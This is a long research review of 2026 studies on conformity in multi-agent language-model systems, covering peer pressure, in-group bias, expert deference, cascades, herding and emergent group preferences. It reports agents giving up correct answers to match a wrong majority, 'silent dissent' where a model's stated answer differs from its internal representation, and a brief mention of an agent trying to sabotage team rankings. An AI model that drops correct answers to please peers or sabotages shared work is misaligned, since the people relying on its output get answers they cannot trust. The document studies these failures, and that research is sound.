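Six copies of a line with no name attached did more damage than lines from six named speakers. But a single copy had the largest effect and each extra copy weakened it, so this is not evidence that repetition persuades. Hu and Qu suggest that many identical lines start to look like a disturbance in the prompt. The two conditions differ in both naming and repetition. With only one line, nothing is repeated, so the 40-point gap there must come from the name. Repeating one named person's line would have been a cleaner test.

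Other work finds that the effect of repetition depends on the model. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), Gemma-3-4b rated claims as truer after seeing them repeatedly, while GPT-5-nano became mildly sceptical of them. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) examines models that must choose between conflicting sources. Telling the models to consider credibility weakened their bias towards repeated claims, but several model families still did not return to their original source preferences.

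The table shows that a model can yield to copies at least as readily as to separate people, which is a serious problem for a group. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a statement is true, and each of its peers is right 70% of the time. If six peers independently answer "false", the agent should switch and be about 95% sure of its new answer. If five of them copied the sixth, the prompt can look identical, but the six answers are worth only one report, and the agent should stay with "true" at about 79% confidence.

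Agents in a real system often share a model, a prompt or a retrieved web page, and in a debate they also read one another's answers. If an agent reads six matching answers and adopts the same one, the next agent reads seven, even though the seventh adds no evidence. A developer who counts agreeing agents at the end therefore cannot tell whether seven agents reached the answer independently or six copied it from one. Counting only the answers given before any exchange excludes copied answers, but it does not remove errors that the agents share.

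### Peers from the agent's own group

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether agents respond only to the answer their peers give or also to whether those peers belong to their own group. They used 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line comparison. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly alone. They then asked it each question in a fresh conversation, after seven scripted participants had all given the same wrong letter without reasons.

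Each participant had a group label, and one sentence in the prompt told the model which group it belonged to. The groups were either meaningless (Blue and Green), AI and human, or the model's own family and GPT. Averaged over the three kinds of group, models adopted the wrong answer 16.7% of the time when it came from their own group and 7.6% when it came from the other group. Without labels, the rate was 13.3%.

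The increase for the model's own group is small, and the evidence for it is fairly weak (p = 0.023, with no correction for the many tests in the study). The direct comparison between the two groups gives much stronger evidence, with a difference of 9.1 points (p < 0.0001), and is fairer because both groups have labels. The colour labels produced the largest gap, 16.4% against 4.2%, and swapping the colours made almost no difference. Models generally discounted outsiders, but human majorities were an exception. Models followed them 11.8% of the time, which was not reliably less often than they followed participants without labels.

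Soffer and colleagues then changed one of the seven participants into an *ally* who gave the right answer. In Asch's experiments, a single ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Without group labels, an ally made no difference to the models on average (14.1% against 13.3%). The four largest models conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. Models with up to 14 billion parameters mostly held on to the majority's answer until the allies were close to outnumbering it. With labels, the ally's effect depended on its group:

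| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An outsider who gave the right answer made models *more* likely to follow their own group's wrong one. Soffer and colleagues call this non-rational, and it certainly is as a way of finding the truth, but it would follow from a simple rule that an outsider's support counts against an answer. The same rule would explain why an ally from the model's own group helps against a majority of outsiders, but not why such an ally failed to help against a majority from that group. In a system that mixes models from several vendors, the one agent that spots an error could make matters worse simply because of its label.

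When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering, conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Conformity was 8.1% with the model's own group and 5.6% with the other group, and neither rate differed reliably from the unlabelled one. The 2.4-point difference between the two groups was still statistically significant (p = 0.001), although Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning neutralises the group effects. The outsider's correction no longer backfired on average.

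These majorities were always wrong, so the lower rate alone cannot show that reasoning improves judgement. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, reasoning also made small models less likely to accept corrections. The researchers suggest that a model's earlier reasoning stays in the conversation and keeps supporting its first answer. That cannot explain the lower rate here, because each test started in a fresh conversation.

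### Why the rates are so far apart

Seven wrong participants changed 13.3% of right answers in one study, and six wrong "Persons" changed 57.4% in the other. Soffer and colleagues included much larger models, but size is not the main reason. Three models appear in both studies, and Qu and colleagues had also tested them with six wrong peers:

| Model | Qu and colleagues, named peers | Hu and Qu, "Person" labels | Soffer and colleagues, no group labels |
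|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 60.9% | at most 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 77.8% | at most 16.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 48.5% | at most 16.9% |

The studies also count different changes of answer. Hu and Qu count a change to any wrong option, while Soffer and colleagues count only a change to the majority's answer. But other options made up 4.4% of the responses in the second study, far too few to explain the difference in results.

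Easier questions probably explain some of the difference between the two studies, but not all of it. On ARC-Challenge, which both studies used, "Person" labels changed 47.1% of right answers, whereas at most one of Soffer and colleagues' 12 models exceeded 32%.

Hu and Qu leave the agent's first answer in the conversation, while Soffer and colleagues remove it. Two other studies suggest that this difference should have made Soffer and colleagues' models yield more often than Hu and Qu's, but they yielded less often. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B yielded much more often when its answer was hidden. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, report an even larger change on factual questions when three peers all gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B yielded on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not.

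The remaining possible explanation is the rest of the prompt. Soffer and colleagues tell the model to "be precise and confident in your judgments" and ask the question once in each conversation. Hu and Qu ask it again right after the model has answered, which may suggest that the answer was wrong. One sign of this is that models abandoned some right answers even when all six lines agreed with them. This explanation is only a guess, because nobody has varied these features one at a time in the same models.

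Small changes to a prompt can have effects this large. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B a line-comparison task with peers who unanimously gave the wrong answer. The model never conformed when the prompt described a routine group task, but it conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt called the task a replication of the Asch experiment, sometimes stating the right answer before overriding it. Two Llama models stayed near zero in both versions. A conformity rate therefore depends on the prompt at least as much as on the model.

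The two main findings are compatible, and the effects of the source are more similar in size than they appear. They can be compared by the odds of switching (the number of switches divided by the number of answers kept). Attributing the answer to an expert panel rather than to no speaker multiplied these odds by 1.9, or by 2.4 in Hu and Qu's regression, which allows for differences between models and questions. Replacing a majority of outsiders with a majority from the model's own group also multiplied them by 2.4. An increase of this size in the odds adds little to the switching rate when most right answers change anyway, but roughly doubles it when few do.

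But the studies do not fully overlap. Soffer and colleagues always included numbered participants, so nobody knows how much of their 13.3% would remain without them. Hu and Qu did not test group membership.

Most of these models are small or no longer recent. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* reports results for newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on sentences with a missing word. When the group chose a word that the model itself sometimes wrote, the model chose it 22 percentage points more often with one participant and 49 points more often with ten. More than one word fits many of these sentences, so a switch is not necessarily a mistake. This experiment also had no version without speakers.

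### Calling the behaviour social

Social psychologists distinguish *informational* conformity, in which a person takes other people's answers as evidence about what is right, from *normative* conformity, in which the person wants to be accepted or to avoid conflict. Hu and Qu's results indicate that most of the effect in models is informational, since a model cannot gain acceptance from text with no speaker. To measure the social part of a revision rate, researchers should first subtract the rate without a speaker. In the "Person" condition, the resulting difference was negative on average.

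Soffer and colleagues' results are harder to explain as a use of evidence, because being in Group Blue says nothing about whether an answer is right. In a further experiment that strengthens their case, they labelled all seven wrong participants as lacking a safety credential and changed only what the model was told about itself. The model followed the participants 2.9% of the time when told it had the credential, 6.2% when not told either way, and 11.8% when told it lacked the credential too. The relation between the model and the participants must therefore matter. This effect can fairly be called social if the word describes which inputs change the answer, without implying a wish to belong. Soffer and colleagues think that models probably picked up the pattern from human writing, where people often trust insiders and doubt outsiders.

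*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find normative conformity. A model had to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. In the prompt, it was given a private preference for one fruit and told that other participants preferred the other. Four of six models voted with the others more often when the vote was public than when it was secret. Making the vote public hardly changed GPT-5.1's behavior unless the vote would also affect its performance review.

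Publicity adds no information about fruit, so Hu and Qu's explanation does not account for this result. However, Bito and colleagues report no measure of uncertainty, and their 120 runs per condition add little evidence because they set most of the models to give nearly the same output every time. The models may also have been acting out what a person would do in such a meeting, much as gpt-oss-120B did once the prompt named the Asch experiment. This distinction may not matter much to a developer, since an agent casts the same vote whether it is compliant or only playing a compliant colleague.

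Psychologists also ask whether people who give in have changed their minds or only what they say. Ni and Zou investigated this by examining the internals of four open models, using questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model must first identify the country as Spain and then its capital as Madrid. If the model's peers all answer "Rome", their answer implies that the country is Italy.

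In three of the four models, agents that gave in and said "Rome" still had a detectable trace of Spain in their internal states when they answered. The trace was strong in Qwen3.5-4B, much weaker in two others and almost absent in Llama-3.1-8B. When the agent's earlier answer was hidden, the trace appeared in all four models. Ni and Zou call such agents silent dissenters, but they say that the dissent is a represented premise and not a belief. This caution is needed because the question alone is enough to produce a trace of Spain. The agents also represented Italy, the country behind their peers' answer.

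## Teams told which member is the expert

Unlike a group label, an agent's expertise can be evidence that its answer is right. If one agent on a team knows more than the rest, the others should give its answers more weight. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, both when they had to work out which agent was the expert and when the prompt told them.

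Most of their tests use ranking tasks from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival, a crew has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 items by how much they would help it survive. Lost at Sea is a similar task about a yacht fire. NASA and the US Coast Guard supplied the reference rankings. A team's error is the total number of places its items are from their reference positions. For example, an item that belongs first but is ranked third adds two. Random rankings of 15 items would have an average error of about 75.

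In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates in a student election. All the agents read the same basic facts, which on their own suggest the wrong order. The right order depends on extra facts that only some agents receive. The largest possible error is 8, and a random order averages 5.

Pappu and colleagues made one agent the expert by giving it all the extra information, such as NASA's reasoning about each item. The teams had four agents, either all Claude 3.5 Haiku, all GPT-4o-mini or two of each. Each agent first ranked the items alone. The agents then shared their rankings, discussed them for four rounds and submitted final rankings separately. A majority vote decided the result, with ties broken at random.

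### Finding the expert and using the expert

A team can do worse than its expert because it doesn't know who the expert is, or because it knows but doesn't follow the expert. Pappu and colleagues measure these failures separately. The *identification gap* is how much a team improves when it learns who the expert is. The *leveraging gap* is how far a team that knows this still falls short of the expert working alone. The table shows average errors, so lower is better, and the gaps are differences between those averages.

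| Task | Team not told | Team told | Expert alone | Identification gap | Leveraging gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 25.08 | 25.35 | 14.76 | −0.27 | 10.59 |
| Lost at Sea | 31.83 | 30.59 | 20.00 | 1.24 | 10.59 |
| Student Body President | 6.13 | 4.57 | 2.53 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference on the two survival tasks. Lost at Sea teams had 55.6% more error than their expert when they were not told who the expert was, and 58.6% more when they were told. The teams' error fell slightly, but the percentage rose because the experts in the second set of runs happened to do a little better alone.

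Student Body President fits the pattern less well, since naming the expert removed about 43% of the shortfall. Teams that weren't told who the expert was did worse than a random order would have. The basic facts had misled three of the four agents, and the team usually went along with those three.

The prompt that named the expert told agents to start from the expert's whole ranking, change an item only for a clear reason, and avoid compromising or averaging. Pappu and colleagues also ran an automatic search for a better prompt on the NASA task. It produced one that told agents to copy the expert exactly unless they had an exceptionally strong reason not to. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. They conclude that the problem lies in the discussion, not the prompt's wording. That seems too strong, because the new wording removed two thirds of the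 gap between the team and the expert, although it did so by leaving the agents very little to discuss.

To test whether discussion confuses agents, Pappu and colleagues gave all four the expert's information. These teams had an average error of 16.22 on the NASA task, 19.11 on Lost at Sea and 1.78 on Student Body President, about the same as one expert alone. There were only nine such teams per task, but the result makes it unlikely that discussion itself caused the losses, which came from mixing one informed agent with three uninformed ones.

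The largest gap on the ranking tasks, 113.4% on NASA Moon Survival, comes from a different test, in which Pappu and colleagues split the expert information among the four agents. Since no member had all of it, the researchers compared the team with an outside agent that did. This comparison measures how well agents share facts, and a team could do worse than the outside agent but still do better than any of its members. When agents on the Student Body President task were told who knew what, their gap was 17.3% with a standard error of 17.7, so the true gap could easily be zero. In other tests of divided information, groups did much worse than an agent with all the facts. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites one with 15 models in which groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single fully informed agent.

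### Compromise and deference

In one NASA conversation, the agents disagreed about where to rank a portable heater. The expert refused to move it up, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and that spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent agreed that these points were valid, then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

Some philosophers of authority argue that an expert's judgement should replace a layperson's own rather than be averaged with it. Pappu and colleagues used this distinction to classify what agents did once they were told who the expert was. They had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in which agents discussed a disagreement with the expert's ranking. The labels showed whether a non-expert deferred to the expert or proposed a middle position, and whether the expert persisted or gave way. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed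 with 94% of the labels.

The next table gives the correlation between how often each behaviour occurred and how far the team fell short of its expert. A positive number means that teams tended to fall further short when the behaviour was more frequent.

| Behaviour | NASA Moon Survival | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Non-experts defer | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
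| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Expert persists | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |

On two tasks, teams did worse when agents compromised more and better when non-experts deferred more. On Lost at Sea, none of the correlations is statistically significant. Pappu and colleagues describe the trends there as consistent with the other tasks, but the trend for expert persistence is in the opposite direction.

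These correlations, from about 30 conversations per task, cannot show that compromise caused the losses. A team whose non-experts start far from the expert's ranking has both more to compromise about and more error to remove. The rewritten NASA prompt is better evidence about the cause, because error fell when the prompt pushed agents towards copying the expert.

Compromise can also be more accurate than deferring to the expert. Suppose each of three non-experts makes errors twice as large as the expert's, and all four agents' errors are independent. The plain average of their answers would still be slightly better than the expert's answer, with a typical error about 10% smaller. Averaging does harm when the non-experts share a mistake, because their errors don't cancel. The non-experts here probably did share mistakes, since they were copies of one or two models working from the same limited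 information.

Pappu and colleagues suspect, much as Du and colleagues did in 2023, that training models to be agreeable makes them seek consensus. Pappu's team didn't compare the models with versions that lacked such training, so this remains a hypothesis. Seeking consensus may also offer some protection, since teams' rankings got only slightly worse when one member tried to sabotage them.

### Two, four and eight agents

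Pappu and colleagues repeated the ranking tasks with teams of two, four and eight agents, each with one expert. Larger teams fell further behind the expert on all three tasks, whether or not they knew who it was. The correlation between team size and the shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59.

If non-experts share the same error, averaging would make larger teams do worse even if their members felt no extra pressure to compromise. Suppose the expert ranks an item 12th, every non-expert ranks it 4th, and the team takes the average. The item ends up 8th in a team of two, 6th in a team of four and 5th in a team of eight, because each added non-expert reduces the expert's influence without adding information. Ideal confidence sharing predicts that larger groups should cope better with weak members. For the group to match its strong member, the others need only 26% of that member's sensitivity in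 a group of eight, compared with 41% in a pair. This prediction assumes that errors are independent and that confidence gives the expert more say.

Teams without an expert seem much less sensitive to size. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 open models in teams of up to 30 identical copies. Going from five copies to 30 changed a team's accuracy after discussion by −3.0 to +1.8 points, averaged over five benchmarks. This fits the idea that larger teams do worse because their members' knowledge is unequal. Pappu and colleagues could have tested this idea more directly with teams of eight experts, but they ran that control only with four.

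All their evidence on compromise and team size comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024, so current models may not dilute an expert's influence to the same degree.

### Are human teams different?

Pappu and colleagues write that human teams, unlike teams of models, reliably match their expert's performance once they know who the expert is. They base this on earlier psychology research and did not test human teams themselves.

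In letters-to-numbers problems, people work out which letter stands for which number by proposing equations and getting feedback. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) reports that groups of three, four and five people needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone. The three group sizes did equally well, so there was no sign of dilution.

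*Expertise in Group Problem-Solving*, a dissertation on the same kind of problem, found that groups matched the best of an equal number of individuals. The groups were already good at recognising their experts, and feedback about members' earlier scores did not make them better at it. The best performer had about twice as much influence as each other member. In a group of four, that would be 40% of the influence, well short of complete deference. So people can match a strong individual while still listening to everyone else, at least when the task gives quick feedback on bad ideas, which a survival ranking does not.

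Human groups look less impressive on the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with discussions among three agents. For each group, it compared the average final score with the best score any member had before the discussion.

| Group | Ended above best starting score | Ended below it |
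|---|---|---|
| People | 18.4% | 47.8% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 26.0% | 26.7% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-14B | 49.7% | 21.7% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-32B | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-20b | 9.7% | 28.3% |

When only one member started with the right answer, groups of agents ended below that member's score about half the time. Human groups did so 53% of the time if the wrong members agreed with each other and 79% if they didn't. Human groups, then, also often lose a right answer that only one member holds, but these people had not been told who was right, so the results don't contradict the claim about known experts.

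Tak and colleagues also gave agents an effectively perfect expert label. After each step, a program converted the quality of every agent's current answer into a confidence level from 1 to 5 and showed it to the others. The groups improved only modestly. Perfect labels in the prompt similarly had only a small effect in DebUnc.

### The best member on each question

Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA, GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA), MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems), and the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers many academic fields at a very high level. Each team had four different models. The HLE team, for example, consisted of GPT-5, which scored 29% alone, and three models that scored between 12.5% and 15%.

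On these benchmarks the "expert" can change from question to question. Pappu and colleagues used the answer key to pick an agent that had answered correctly before the discussion. If several had, they picked one at random, and if none had, they picked the model with the best overall accuracy. They compared the team with an ideal team that succeeds whenever at least one member starts with the right answer. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

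| Benchmark | Best single model | Team not told | Team told | At least one member right | Identification gap | Leveraging gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| HLE | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

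Across the five benchmarks, teams told which member was the expert scored 3.7% to 24.2% below the ideal. On HLE, they scored 36.0%, about 24% below the ideal of 47.5%, while teams that were not told scored 28.0%, or 41.1% below it. The paper's conclusion reports that teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1% "even when told who the expert is", but those figures are for the teams that were not told.

The same numbers only partly support the claim that teams mainly fail to use experts they can identify. The claim holds on MMLU-Pro and HLE, but on the other three benchmarks teams lost more from not knowing whom to follow.

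The ideal partly measures luck. Identical copies of a model have no expert among them, yet Fortuna and Bertalanič found that at least one of 30 copies was right on 54.4% of grade-school word problems, compared with 34.3% for a single copy. The scores are low because most of their models had to answer before reasoning. When an agent happens to be right on one question, the others may have no way to tell.

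It is more useful to compare the teams with the model that is best over the whole benchmark. Teams that were told which member is the expert beat that model on four of the five benchmarks, for example by 83% to 78% on GPQA Diamond. Teams that were not told never beat it. They came within two points on four benchmarks and were 10.5 points behind on MATH-500. With 100 questions per benchmark, each accuracy has a standard error of up to five points, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

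Even if the teams told who their expert was really did have a lead, that doesn't show that discussion can make a team better than its best member. The expert's name came from the answer key, and a program that copied that agent's first answer would have matched the ideal without discussion. A developer usually knows at most which model is strongest overall, and always deferring to that model would match its performance but never beat it. Pappu and colleagues did not test benchmark teams that had only this information.

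The teams that weren't told which member was the expert are therefore the fairer test, and they did better than the paper's title suggests. Pappu and colleagues also took a majority vote among the four models without discussion. On HLE, the vote was right 14% of the time, half as often as GPT-5 alone, while teams that discussed the questions were right 28% of the time. Discussion beat the vote on all five benchmarks, by between 2 and 14 points. Among copies of one model, voting often does as well as debate or better. But when one member is much stronger than the rest, a vote can lose most of that member's advantage. Discussion closed more than half of the gap between the vote and the best single model on four benchmarks, but only 2 of 12.5 points on MATH-500.

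Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that a vote among different models scored lower than the strongest model alone. Their best mix of five scored 83.2%, compared with 86.8% for its top member. But at rough numerical estimates, the average of five small models beat the best of the five. It was off by 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for the best model alone, because the models' errors partly cancelled.

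Discussion may improve such estimates further. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of different models reached more accurate estimates than the average of their three opening answers in all four domains tested. No one told them which model was the expert. Blending opinions can work well on this kind of task, where the models' errors differ and no single agent has all the relevant information.

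## Large populations of agents that see each other's choices

In a debate, agents usually answer once before reading each other's answers, so the group starts with some independent answers. In larger systems, agents often act one after another, and each sees what earlier agents chose. This can produce a *cascade*, in which each agent follows the earlier ones and a chance early choice can determine the outcome.

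Economists described the basic case in 1992. Suppose agents take turns saying whether a statement is true, and each agent's private judgement is right 70% of the time. If the first two agents agree, their answers outweigh the third agent's own judgement, so it should repeat them even if it privately disagrees. Every later agent is in the same position, so none of these repeated answers adds information. The first two agents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they differ, their answers cancel out and the next two start again. The agents therefore settle on the wrong answer in 9 of 58 cases, or about 16%, however large the population is. A majority vote among 101 such agents judging separately would almost never be wrong.

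Each agent in this example behaves sensibly. The information is lost because agents pass on their choices and keep their private judgements to themselves.

### The same songs in parallel worlds

A song can top a chart because people like it or because it got an early lead, and a single chart cannot show which. In their 2006 Music Lab experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts therefore had people choose among the same 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate "worlds", each with its own download counts. If different songs become hits in different worlds, the songs alone cannot explain the difference.

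In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a version with 13 language models and 168,480 agents. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from training, and presented only titles and lyrics. Each agent had a short persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised the song's count, which the next agent saw. A high count could make an agent more likely to pick a song and could also make the song look better when the agent read its lyrics.

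Each model had 17 worlds. In one independent world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, the agents saw the counts, but the titles were in random order. In another eight, the agents saw the counts and the titles were ranked by count. All counts started at zero.

To measure how far a chart moved from the model's independent taste, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

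D = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)),

where *p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share of the recommendations in a world with counts and *q*(*i*) is its share in the independent world. *D* is zero if the two charts are identical. Divergence averaged about nine times the human level when agents saw counts, and about four times when the list was also ranked. The multiple is smaller with ranked lists only because people's divergence rose more than the models' did.

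They also measured *unpredictability*, the average difference in a song's share between two worlds run under the same conditions. With ranked lists it was 0.0239, averaged over the 13 models, compared with 0.0028 between two random halves of the independent world. These differences are small because each is for a single song out of 48. Turning one ranked world's chart into another's would require moving about 57% of the recommendations to different songs, compared with about 7% for the two independent halves. Which songs became hits therefore depended heavily on chance when agents could see the counts, even though each model's choices were stable when they couldn't.

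### Early choices and later correction

If luck decides which songs become hits, the first few agents' choices should have a large effect. Hashemi and colleagues correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later agents in the same world. The table shows these correlations alongside the correlations with the independent world.

| | Independent world, counts shown | Independent world, ranked list | First 30 agents, counts shown | First 30 agents, ranked list |
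|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Part of the correlation between the first 30 agents' choices and later shares reflects real appeal, because 30 choices already show some of a model's preferences. In the worst cases, though, appeal can explain very little of it. With Gemma 3 4B and a ranked list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while the independent world hardly predicted the final shares (0.118).

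The five reasoning models did much better than the other eight. With ranked lists, the other eight diverged 3.2 times as far from their independent tastes as the reasoning models did, and were nearly twice as unpredictable. More capable models also did better. With ranked lists, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85.

It is hard to tell whether reasoning or a high score matters more, since most of the reasoning models also had high scores. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3.1, run without reasoning, had similar scores (19 and 21). With ranked lists, the correlation between a model's charts and its independent taste was 0.63 for R1 and 0.32 for V3.1, which suggests that reasoning helps in its own right. But the correlation was only 0.39 for GPT-5 nano, another reasoning model with a score of 19.

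A cascade can also correct itself if later agents rely more on their own taste. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. In the human data, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with counts alone and from 0.58 to 0.66 with ranked lists. It rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. Among the models, the correlation rose in some cases and fell in others, and the average change with ranked lists was close to zero.

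How to interpret a model's failure to improve depends on how much it had to correct. GPT-5 had little to correct, since its charts correlated above 0.8 with its independent taste in both conditions, but Gemma 3 4B had a lot. Hashemi and colleagues also note that correction might still happen in longer runs.

### How much the human comparison can show

The human figures come from a different experiment. People listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People also decided how many songs to try. In the original version without ranking, people saw the songs in a grid, while the agents always saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues call the human results a qualitative benchmark, which seems right.

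The result also depends on the measure. Models herded far more than people when herding was measured by divergence. But when it was measured by correlation with independent taste, reasoning models matched people when shown counts and did better than people when the list was ranked. Three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were also slightly less unpredictable than people with ranked lists. The average model in this experiment herded more than people did, but the best models may not have.

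People strongly preferred titles near the top of a list, but most models had little such preference when the order was random. Some of the human herding with ranked lists may therefore have come from a habit of starting at the top, so the models could be more sensitive to popularity itself than the ranked comparison suggests.

Following the counts was not necessarily a mistake either. The agents had to decide what to recommend to others, and a song's popularity is some evidence that others will like it. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because some choices may copy earlier ones. Every recommendation raised a song's count by the same amount, however confident the agent was, and the agents could not tell which choices were copies because they saw neither reasons nor confidence.

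### The same agents in larger groups

Hashemi and colleagues kept the size of their worlds fixed, but Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied population size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They used the *naming game*, in which a population settles on a common word. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and isn't told that it belongs to a larger population.

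Running thousands of language-model agents this way would be very expensive. But an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely the model was to choose each word given each memory. They simulated populations from these probabilities, after checking that the simulations closely matched runs with real models. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and 11 pairs of words.

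In populations of 24, interaction sometimes amplified, created or reversed a preference. For example, agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" settled on "African" more often. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". The direction of the effect also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models behaved almost identically when choosing between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his".

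A population of agents can develop a preference that its members lack at the start, because agents can respond unequally to what they remember. Flint and colleagues measured an agent's individual preference before it had any memories, which would not reveal this effect. Suppose agents start out choosing A and B equally often, but choose A 80% of the time after meeting A and B 90% of the time after meeting B. In a large population, A's share falls from 50% to 45% in the next round, then to 41.5%, and finally levels off at one third.

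Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. When there are few agents, a lucky run of early matches can determine the outcome before a slight imbalance has any effect, but this luck averages out as the population grows, leaving the imbalance to determine the outcome. For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the population grew. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

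A few large Llama populations never settled on one word. In a smaller test where agents also gave short justifications for their choices, groups still developed preferences that single agents lacked, and these preferences were stronger in larger groups.

A test with 20 agents may therefore not predict what 2,000 will do, even with the same model and task. But the experiment covers only copies of one model choosing between two words. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what agents choose alone and what they choose together, and this gap need not conflict with human values.

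### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

In the naming game, agents gain points by agreeing. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026) removed that incentive. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions. Then, one at a time, agents saw the current opinions of all the others and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt did not ask them to agree.

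For nine of the ten models, one formula described the choices well. Let *m* be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is then

P(m) = ½(1 + tanh(βm)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function and β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*. Suppose 60 agents out of 100 hold the first opinion, so *m* is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses that opinion with a probability of 55%, and the majority tends to shrink. If β is 1, the probability is 60% and the majority stays about the same. If β is 2, it is 69%, and the majority tends to grow.

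A growing majority doesn't guarantee complete agreement. Even when all the other agents agree, an agent with β = 2 picks the opposite opinion 1.8% of the time. That means about one dissenter at any moment among 50 agents, and about 18 among 1,000. The expected number of dissenters falls to one when β is about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

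In most of the models, β also fell as the group grew. Complete agreement therefore became impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o. The limit for GPT-4 Turbo was roughly 1,000, though De Marzo and colleagues timed only one run of that size. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

More capable models generally had higher limits. De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people thought to fit in an informal human group, but reading a list of 1,000 choices is very different from maintaining relationships with 1,000 people. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports that De Marzo told ScienceAlert the results show only that a basic ingredient is present.

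Larger groups settle more reliably in the naming game but less reliably in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, probably because of what each agent sees. An agent in the naming game remembers five encounters whether the population has ten members or 10,000, whereas the list each agent sees in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment grows with the group.

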